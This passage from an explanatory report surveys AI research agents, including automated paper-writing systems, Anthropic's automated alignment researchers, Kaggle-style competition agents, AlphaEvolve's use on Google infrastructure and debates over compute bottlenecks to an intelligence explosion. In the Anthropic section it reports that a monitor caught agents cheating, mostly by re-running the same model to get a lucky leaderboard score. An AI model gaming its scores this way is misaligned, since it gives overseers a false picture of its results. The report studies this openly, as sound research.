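| OpenAI, 722 manuscripts | OpenAI | about 4,000 | 372 groups, many unverified |

The success rates in the table depend at least as much on the choice of problems as on the systems. The First Proof organisers had already solved their ten problems, so each was known to have a proof. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems have solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques, according to Bloom, who deliberately avoided such problems. AlphaProof Nexus and Astra both settled about 3 percent of their lists of Erdős problems, but Astra's list was much harder.

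Bloom's list also leaves out problems AI had already solved. He chose from problems still open in August 2026, after OpenAI had announced Astra's solutions to Erdős problems 146 and 183, which Bloom describes as famous in their field. A list drawn up in July would probably have included both. If Astra could have solved them again for less than $300 each, its score would have been four out of 70, almost double the published 3 percent.

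## Research agents that choose and run their own experiments

In the tests on open conjectures, people chose the problems and a program checked the answers. Most research also requires deciding which hypothesis to test, how to test it and when to give up on it. Several groups have built agents that make some of these decisions.

Some of these agents choose their own experiments, but a person still sets the question and the measure of success, as with AlphaEvolve. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a Google system in which a language model and a tree search rewrite scientific software to raise a quality measure. Its tasks include geospatial analysis, time series forecasting and predicting neural activity in zebrafish. ERA reaches expert level when it explores and combines research ideas from outside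 sources, so its success depends partly on which ideas it tries. Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, works on a smaller scale. An agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, and a fixed measure such as training loss shows whether each change helped, according to the overview *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

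### Systems that write whole papers

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a more ambitious system from Sakana AI that generates machine learning research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. Each paper costs about $15, most of it for model calls for coding and writing.

Judging such papers probably costs far more than producing them. If an expert earning $150 an hour needs two hours to assess one, the assessment costs $300, or 20 times as much as the paper. The earlier break-even rule then strongly favours better papers over more papers. If a system's papers were good twice as often, it would be worth paying up to $330 for each, 22 times the original price.

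Its successor ran experiments as a tree search and didn't need the code templates that people wrote for the first version. Sakana's team submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. According to the author contributions in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and Hu, 2025), these three authors read and checked many generated papers to choose the submissions. The success rate after expert selection was therefore one in three. The rate per generated paper must be lower, and it depends on how many papers the system wrote.

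Peer review is also a noisy evaluator. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer who submits enough papers of the same quality will eventually get one accepted, and doesn't have to mention the others.

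*CodeScientist* (2025) describes a system that generated about 2,000 ideas for experiments by randomly combining 57 recent papers on AI agents and virtual environments. To save money, a domain expert reviewed a sample until they had found 50 ideas that seemed workable and different enough from one another. The system then attempted each idea five times. The 250 experiments cost an average of $4.23 each, or about $1,060 in total.

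Five attempts at each of the 2,000 ideas would have cost about $42,000, so the expert's choice saved around $41,000. As with an evaluation cascade, nobody knows whether this filter discarded any good ideas, because nobody ran the other 1,950.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system with the narrower task of improving on one published paper. Its developers needed one successful idea per paper and tested about ten. They credit the low number to the system's analysis of each paper's limitations, but still list the computing cost of finding a good idea as a main problem. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for autonomous discovery more generally. The paper has 37 authors with 20 affiliations, so the people on such a project may cost more than the computing.

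### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run the most informative comparison between agents and people. In March 2026 it reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is a larger study. It covers ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open language models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

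Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. In each cycle, an agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing its results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. The final score was the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed on any of them scored zero. A method also had to preserve the model's general abilities.

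The agents proposed 1,601 methods, or about 160 per behaviour. Their model calls cost roughly $4 per agent per hour, so a full run of five agents cost at most $960. A full run also used about 80 GPU-hours for training.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours per idea and earned $150 an hour, so one idea could cost $1,200, more than all the model calls in a run. Chen and colleagues tested each idea with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents' best method closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for the researchers.

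The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, which inflates it. The benchmarks have around 200 test examples each. If the untrained model scores 50 percent, a method's average over three benchmarks varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 4 points of the gap. The luckiest of 150 equally good methods would then score about 11 points above its true performance, so luck explains only a small part of the 65-point difference on deception.

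A larger problem is that the agents could learn from their results, while each researcher submitted a written idea, saw no scores and could not revise it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea, and 8.6 hours on the four behaviours where a valid human idea scored above zero. At the average rate for a 48-hour run, that is roughly 20 to 30 methods. The researchers had submitted about four ideas per behaviour. If both sides' proposals had been equally good and independent, the agents would have had an even chance of beating the best of four ideas after only four methods. Their early proposals were therefore probably no better than the researchers', although one or two slow runs could have raised the averages. The agents did have many more tries, and they got a score after each one.

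Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents either. Chen and colleagues gave each of 30 runs one researcher's idea as a starting point, and these runs performed about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. In a further test on jailbreaks, they compared teams given no human idea, one shared idea, or five different ideas, with seven runs of each. The teams with five ideas tried more varied methods at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. When experiments are easy to run and scores are reliable, the first idea seems to matter little because the search soon moves away from it.

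### What the agents were allowed to change

The kinds of method allowed mattered much more than the starting idea. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with three sets of restrictions, and every run proposed at least 150 methods.

| Methods allowed | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Any | 26.4% |
| Training on example answers plus self-distillation, any data | 18.7% |
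| Training on example answers, existing public data only | 6.0% |
| Training on example answers, any data | 4.5% |

Self-distillation trains a model to match the output probabilities of a version of itself. Allowing this one technique raised the best result from 4.5 to 18.7 percent. The run with the lowest result proposed the most methods, so extra volume did not make up for a search space without good solutions. Each row had only one run, so the difference between the last two rows is uninformative, but the larger differences are hard to attribute to chance. The same pattern appeared in problems with fixed formulations, such as the uncertainty inequality with four terms.

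The choice of benchmarks also mattered. One team of agents tried to protect a model against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document take control of the model, but received scores from only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9 and 2.0 percent on two others. For jailbreaks, three teams, each with eight agents, optimised their methods for different benchmarks. They proposed 1,188 methods and tested 453, and on average the winning methods made almost no difference on benchmarks the teams had not seen. In the main study, people had selected and checked the sets of benchmarks, and the results depend heavily on that work.

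Even with several benchmarks, the winning method did little or no better than one near the middle of the ranking. Chen and colleagues audited four methods for each of two behaviours in simulated conversations, where a lower score means safer behaviour. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. On deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7. Much of the search beyond the middle of the ranking may have produced gains only on the benchmarks, though eight methods are too few to be sure.

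The agents also sometimes exploited noise in the scores. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 trajectories, and in 26 of these the agent re-ran the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. One of these re-runs reached the top three on its leaderboard.

### Search rules and noisy scores in competitions

Agents for machine-learning competitions face the same noise, and researchers have measured its effect. In the Kaggle competitions of MLE-bench, an agent can check its programs on validation data that it sets aside from the training data, but the medal depends on hidden test data.

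Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, divide an agent into operators, the prompts that make a model draft, debug or improve a solution, and a search policy, the rule that picks the solution to work on next. They compared three policies on 22 competitions, with 24 hours and one GPU per run: greedy search, an evolutionary policy, and Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against neglected ones.

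With AIDE's original operators, a better search policy made little difference. Toledo and colleagues then rewrote the operators. The new versions prompt the model to write simple solutions first and more complex ones later, show it only the earlier attempts relevant to the current step, and encourage longer reasoning. Combined with the best policy, they raised the medal rate from 39.6 to 47.7 percent. Running AIDE in more reliable software had already raised its medal rate by 10.7 points over the published result, more than the gain from the new design.

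Picking the final solution by its test score, which a real competitor can't see, would have added another 9 to 13 points. The agents had therefore often found a better solution than the one they submitted. Choosing more accurately among the existing candidates would have helped at least as much as redesigning the agent did.

Toledo and colleagues called this overfitting to the validation data. A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), attributes most of it to noise. In the earlier systems, each agent made its own validation split and reported its own score, so a lucky split or a bug could give a bad solution the highest score. In AIRA2, a separate program scores every solution on the same hidden data, and a second hidden set decides the final submission. If the search had overfitted the first set, selecting on the second should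 have worked much better, but the difference was marginal.

The table shows average percentile ranks against human competitors in 30 competitions, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points. All versions except the one in the last row used Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Version | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
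| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 8 GPUs, no evolution (best-of-N) | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 8 GPUs, agents score their own solutions | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| 8 GPUs, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

With self-reported scores, two more days of searching on eight GPUs did not improve results. Using a consistent evaluator improved results by 15 points after 24 hours and almost 20 after 72.

Best-of-N on eight GPUs reached 65.2, close to the 63.5 that evolution reached on a single GPU with one-eighth of the computation. Feedback between tries helped much more here than in several of the earlier comparisons at equal budgets, perhaps partly because there were few tries. On competitions that need a lot of computation, an agent that runs one experiment at a time evaluates only about 1 to 20 candidates a day, so independent sampling has few candidates to choose from.

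The system needed far less experimental computation with the stronger model. It reached 71.7 in 3 hours (24 GPU-hours) with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but took 24 hours (192 GPU-hours) to reach practically the same score with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Doubling the GPUs from four to eight had no clear effect after the first few hours.

A newer model doesn't always help an older design this much. In a controlled test in *MARS* (2026), AIDE won medals in 15.6 percent of attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8 percent with Gemini 3 Pro, a difference within the noise. The share of valid submissions fell from 68.9 to 55.6 percent. Results have still improved quickly across systems. On all 75 competitions, *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 76.0 percent with 48 hours per competition, compared with 29.3 percent for a 2025 system that had 12 hours and an older model. Because the models, hours and designs all changed,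 these figures don't show which change mattered most.

Evidence is mixed on whether an agent should try many different approaches. On eight research problems, *FML-bench* (2025) found that agents with more varied attempts did better. A larger study with the same name, *FML-bench* (2026), compared six agents on 18 tasks and found no significant link between final performance and either variety or computing cost. A simple greedy search nearly matched the best tree search. Greedy search tended to work better where improvements were plentiful, and broader search where they were rare. An agent that switched to broader exploration when progress stalled beat all six. Variety may be worth pursuing only once the obvious improvements have run out. That would fit Anthropic's results, where scores kept rising while the variety of ideas slowly declined.

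### Forecasting results before the experiment

An agent could run fewer experiments if it could predict which ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which one had done better on the paper's benchmarks. Language models extracted the pairs, and people checked the 1,585 used as the test set.

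Existing models did badly. GPT-4.1 got 51.9 percent right even with a tool that found and summarised related papers, and more advanced models did about as well or slightly better. After training on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 reached 77 percent. Each model judged every pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and had to be right both times for the answer to count as correct. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and a model with a consistent but useless preference would score 50.

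Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in natural language processing. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs, for about nine minutes per person, and the majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent). The trained system was right on 29 (64.4 percent), but the seven-pair gap could easily be partly luck. The most accurate experts on each topic, chosen after seeing the answers, would together have got 27 right. It is safer to conclude only that the experts, with about nine minutes each, predicted the results no better than chance.

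Such a test could be worthless if the model remembered published results. To prevent this, at least one idea in every test pair dates from after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool could find only earlier papers. Other clues are harder to remove. Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, and authors usually report that their own method won, so a model could score well by recognising which idea was theirs. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when the newer idea was the loser, or when they attached a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea, but the system slightly favoured longer descriptions.

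The cleanest check used 35 ideas that researchers had already implemented in an unpublished project. The system's accuracy was 63.6 percent, well below the 77 percent on published pairs. The drop may come from leaked clues in the published pairs or from harder comparisons, so 64 percent is probably the better estimate of such a system's accuracy on a new project.

A little probability theory shows how many experiments that accuracy could save. If forecasts and results both follow normal distributions, a forecaster who ranks a random pair correctly with probability $q$ has a correlation with the true results of

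$$\rho = \sin\!\left(\pi\left(q-\tfrac12\right)\right).$$

The idea with the best forecast out of $N$ then lies on average $\rho\,m_N$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_N$ is again the average best of $N$ draws, which is 2.50 for $N = 100$.

| Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation | True quality of the top-ranked idea out of 100 | Random ideas to test for the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|
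| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 63.6% | 0.41 | 1.04 | 4 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.88 | 20 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.50 | 100 |

At 63.6 percent, running only the top-ranked idea is worth about as much as testing four ideas at random. If the agent runs the ten top-ranked ideas, the best result should match the best of about 40 random ones. At 77 percent, running the top-ranked idea is worth about 20 random tests. These figures are optimistic for an agent, because its own ideas may resemble one another more than the methods in published papers do, which would make them harder to rank.

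*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later trained small models to make such forecasts using results from public leaderboards, and they matched or beat much larger general models. However, the leaderboard records contain errors, and the data covers only natural language processing. The study also did not test whether the forecasts help an agent that generates ideas, so it does not show that they reduce the number of experiments needed.

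### Unpublished research questions

All the systems with good results so far had a score to improve. To test agents without one, Kirgis and colleagues gave them the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' own authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as conference reviewers would.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a tabular model's input data has changed since training. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model used in Anthropic's August study, and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and GPU time for experiments.

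The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable text. This surprised the project's collaborators, 9 of 11 of whom had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it could not fix.

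Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and unclear writing. Both reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas. The agents went wrong afterwards, when they tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and never returned to them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

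The agent working on data changes tried about six approaches, all of which failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could do better. At the 95 percent confidence level, six failures rule out only success rates above about 39 percent per approach. If one approach in five worked, six tries would still all fail about a quarter of the time.

More money would probably not have helped these two agents, because both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. Automated reviewers read their drafts over about fifteen rounds, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Both papers were bad, so the experiment didn't test whether the automated reviewers would recognise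 a good one. If they could, their reviews would provide the missing score, and an agent could try many approaches and keep the best.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It improved on the earlier attempt by using a real dataset, but it again ran experiments too small to settle the question and made no new contribution. The earlier agent spent too little and this one spent too fast, so neither had a good sense of how much evidence each idea deserved.

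In Anthropic's study, people had made most of these decisions before Claude Opus 4.8 started, including the benchmarks, the length of each experiment and the rule for comparing methods. Every result went onto a shared leaderboard. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to set their own standards. The same model did well in the first study and badly in the second, which suggests that it was weaker at making these decisions than at carrying them out. The studies also differ in their tasks, software and measures of success, so the comparison is suggestive but not controlled.

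The evidence against the agents is also narrow. It comes from two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not report that they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Some of the project's leaders are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, a bias they disclose. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. They also point out that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI laboratories involves open-ended questions like these rather than raising a well-defined score.

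## What the results imply when each experiment is expensive

In most of the searches so far, a candidate could be tested within seconds, minutes or a few hours. Google has also used AlphaEvolve on the systems that run its data centres and train its models, where a bad change could do a lot of damage. Its engineers did this by finding tests that needed far less computing than the systems themselves.

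### Google's own computing systems

Borg, the software that manages Google's data centres, assigns each incoming job to a machine. A machine with no free memory can't take another job, even if half of its processor capacity is idle, so poor assignments waste computing power. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that ranks the machines available for a job. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The winning rule gives the machine the score

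$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

A machine scores −3 if the job would use half of its free processor capacity and half of its free memory. It scores about −10 if the job would use 90 percent of the free processor capacity and 10 percent of the free memory. The rule therefore favours machines on which the job would use similar shares of both.

The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past jobs on past states of Google's machines, so no candidate had to run in a real data centre. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so a bad candidate could waste capacity but not break a job. The team checked the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then installed it everywhere. This was the only full-scale test, and it came after the simulator had rejected every other candidate. The rule recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing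 capacity on average.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, or low-level program, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel splits each large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the details of the chip. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. It didn't have to train a model, because tile size affects how long a multiplication takes but not its result. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave half to the search and kept the other half for testing. The kernel became 23 percent faster on average, Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent, and days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering.

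From these figures, the kernel probably accounts for only about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would save no more than that.

In a third project, AlphaEvolve worked on attention, the operation a language model uses to weigh the parts of its input against one another. It edited the compiler's output for a heavily used model that runs on GPUs. The evaluator timed each version and compared its results with the original code's on random inputs. This check takes little computing but can miss rare errors, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. The attention kernel became 32 percent faster and the code around it 15 percent faster.

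AlphaEvolve's change to an arithmetic circuit in a TPU was smaller. It removed some unnecessary bits, the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and the design software independently found the same saving at a later stage.

In a May 2026 update from DeepMind, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, it found better rules for what a computer should discard from its fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. It cut write amplification in Google's Spanner database, the ratio of data written to storage to data in the original request, by 20 percent. It also suggested compiler changes that reduced the storage footprint of software by nearly 9 percent. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's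 quality. The software company Schrödinger used it to make its models of the forces between atoms about four times faster to train and run.

The update doesn't report sample counts, evaluator costs or failed projects. Klarna's case is the most interesting for expensive experiments, because a model's quality can't be measured by timing it. However, Novikov and colleagues don't describe the evaluator used in that case.

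### Why large training runs are harder

A short test shows how fast a kernel is. Finding out whether a new architecture, optimiser or set of training data improves a large model is much harder, because it usually requires training the model. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, notes that the effect of a new training method on a leading model may not be clear until the developer has spent millions of dollars on computing. At $1 million per candidate, a search with 1,000 candidates would cost $1 billion, and one with 150, the number ShinkaEvolve used, would cost $150 million.

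A hypothetical training run on 10,000 chips for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours, 72,000 times the 100 compute-hours that AlphaEvolve can use to evaluate one candidate. By the earlier break-even rule, a better proposal is worth almost any number of model calls when evaluation takes this much compute. However, the rule only compares two ways of reaching a target, and a laboratory may lack the resources for either.

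Researchers disagree about what this means for AI agents that do AI research. If the number or skill of researchers rose enormously while the number of chips stayed the same, progress might speed up enormously, or a shortage of computing for experiments might soon limit it.

### The argument that computing is the bottleneck

Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a large model will help, so they have to test it. A million agents could write the code for every planned experiment in a day, but would then have to wait for chips. They could also design experiments that waste less computing, but only until no waste was left. Progress would then slow, because people find the easy improvements first and each later one takes more experiments.

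Laboratories already spend heavily on experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 percent of its research and development computing power for the final training runs of its models and the other 90 percent for experiments.

Better algorithms may also need more computing before they are any use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which methods for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula

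$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T,$$

where $C$ is a model's capability, $A$ the quality of the algorithms and $T$ the computing used for training. If $T$ is 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles $C$ from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Agents that invented brilliant algorithms would have to wait for more chips before anyone benefited.

### The argument that better research needs less computing

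*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, disputes this conclusion. It argues that researchers need experiments rather than computing as such, and that each experiment can be made to need less computing. An algorithm that halves the computing needed to train a model allows twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Agents with plenty of time could also think of better ideas, design better tests, use smaller models and stop failing runs early.

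A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Forethought answers that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing over the past ten years. The world can therefore run fewer such experiments than before, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against a hard limit on that progress, though growth in the number of researchers and small experiments over those years may have hidden a partial one.

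Forethought also points out that a shortage of computing would have to block every route to better AI. Agents might, for example, improve the software around a model or have models generate useful training data. Skill may matter as well as numbers. The median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee.

Much of this argument depends on how well a small experiment predicts a large one. Suppose a small test costs a thousandth of a full training run, and a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas this way and then runs the best one at full size. Together, these cost as much as two full runs. If the small and large results have a correlation of 0.6, the chosen idea is on average about as good as the best of 24 ideas tested at full size. At a correlation of 0.8, it is about as good as the best of 130. At 0.2, it is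 only about as good as the best of two, which the laboratory could have found at the same cost by testing two ideas at full size.

The faster improvement of large models doesn't by itself show that small tests are bad predictors. A test that understates every gain by the same proportion still ranks the ideas correctly. Small tests mislead only when some ideas work at one size and not at another. Some ideas clearly carry over. METR mentions that researchers invented Muon, a now widely used optimiser, for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a very small language model as fast as possible.

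### Estimates of how far labour can replace computing

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$ (not a standard deviation here). When $\sigma$ is below 1, two inputs are complements, so unlimited amounts of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. When $\sigma$ is above 1, they can. Forethought uses a standard formula in which computing and research labour both equal 1 today and have equal weight. If computing stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, the speed of progress can't exceed

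$$2^{\,\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

times its current value. The table gives this ceiling and, from the same formula, the speed with 100 and 1,000 times as much labour.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
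| 1.00 | 10 | 32 | none |

An estimate of $\sigma$ for American manufacturing is about 0.7, which would limit AI research to roughly six times its current speed. Forethought thinks a limit below 10 times is implausible and suspects that $\sigma$ lies between 0.83 and 1. It puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40 percent. These figures come mostly from intuition about what unlimited researchers could do. Manufacturing data may be a poor guide, since a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a small-scale experiment, but Forethought has no measurement from AI research to use instead.

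Davidson and Houlden later estimated the chance of a smaller acceleration for the same organisation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60 percent chance that automated AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

The equal weights are another weak point. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's analysis, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reader imagines a world with the same computing but a single, slow AI researcher. The formula would cap progress at the same multiple of that researcher's pace, although real laboratories have presumably passed that cap long ago. The ceiling therefore depends on whether laboratories are currently short of labour or of computing. Cunningham and colleagues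 cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries. If labour has a weight of one third, the ceiling at $\sigma = 0.83$ falls from 32 to about 8. If computing has that weight instead, the ceiling rises to about 240.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure $\sigma$ in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If $K$ is a laboratory's research computing, $H$ its number of employees, $w$ the wage and $r$ the price of computing, a laboratory that minimises its costs will choose

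$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}.$$

$\sigma$ measures how strongly a laboratory shifts towards computing when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. At that value, if the relative price of computing fell tenfold, a laboratory would use about 380 times as much of it per employee. Labour and computing would be easy to substitute for each other, and there would be no ceiling.

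They then replaced computing with the number of experiments as large as the laboratory's biggest training runs. A unit of computing became cheaper over the decade, but the runs grew so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

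The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that it equalled one third of training computing at every firm in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, but that number is the key input in the second version. If the true ratio was stable but not one third, the error would be harmless because it would change only the constant in the equation. If the ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

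### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid choosing a formula for labour and computing. They ask whether each improvement in AI helps research enough for progress to keep accelerating while human labour and computing stay fixed. This happens if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the percentage gain in algorithms from 1 percent more research effort
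- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point of AI capability
- the gain in capability, in points, from better algorithms

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the first quantity to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The historical link between the index and training compute suggests about 6.5 for the third. The second therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 percent.

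The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI coding tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point. They add that research speeds up less than engineering because labour is only one input to research. A shortage of computing for experiments would reduce the second quantity further, so their test allows for a bottleneck even if $\sigma$ is unknown.

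However, the comparison reverses under another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With only that figure changed, the first quantity becomes about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. The gain per point has probably also been rising, so an average over the period may understate its current value. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose". They find none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

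*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is a newer model of the same feedback loop. Its author warns that it doesn't describe the conditions under which a shortage of computing power for experiments or training would prevent an explosion.

### What discovery systems add to the dispute

METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun comes close to a direct experiment. METR gave six AI models continuous access to 4 GPU servers and asked each to speed up a program that already trained a small language model in about 86 seconds. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, which seems to support the view that experiments are the bottleneck. But the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars, and METR thinks a less wasteful setup would probably not have raised the best result, so the agents seem to have run out of good ideas before they ran out of computing.

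The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR timed their programs again, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. METR estimated from interviews with two contributors that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to gain each 1 percent of speed. The agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget that ranged from $0 to $3,000, depending on the model. METR ran each model only once, and its estimate for people is very uncertain.

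People also make many failed attempts. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, contributors to the speedrun spent most of their time on ideas that failed, while the 82 successful steps made training 33 times faster, an average speedup of about 4 percent per step.

In the competition tests by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, using a stronger model also helped far more than doubling the GPUs from four to eight. This supports the view that better proposals can replace experiments, at least when an experiment takes hours on one GPU. Models that forecast experimental results are only modestly accurate, which suggests that agents still can't skip most tests. None of these studies varied both agent skill and computing supply on large training runs, so they don't provide a value of $\sigma$ for the disputed case.

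Google's results show only that code evolution can speed up the parts of AI development that have a fast and accurate test. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with such parts, but warn that the speedup may be temporary. Once the improved part takes up little of the total time, the other parts limit progress. The Gemini kernel takes up about 5 percent of training time, so it is already close to that point. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the 1 percent cut in training time equals about three days of ordinary progress.

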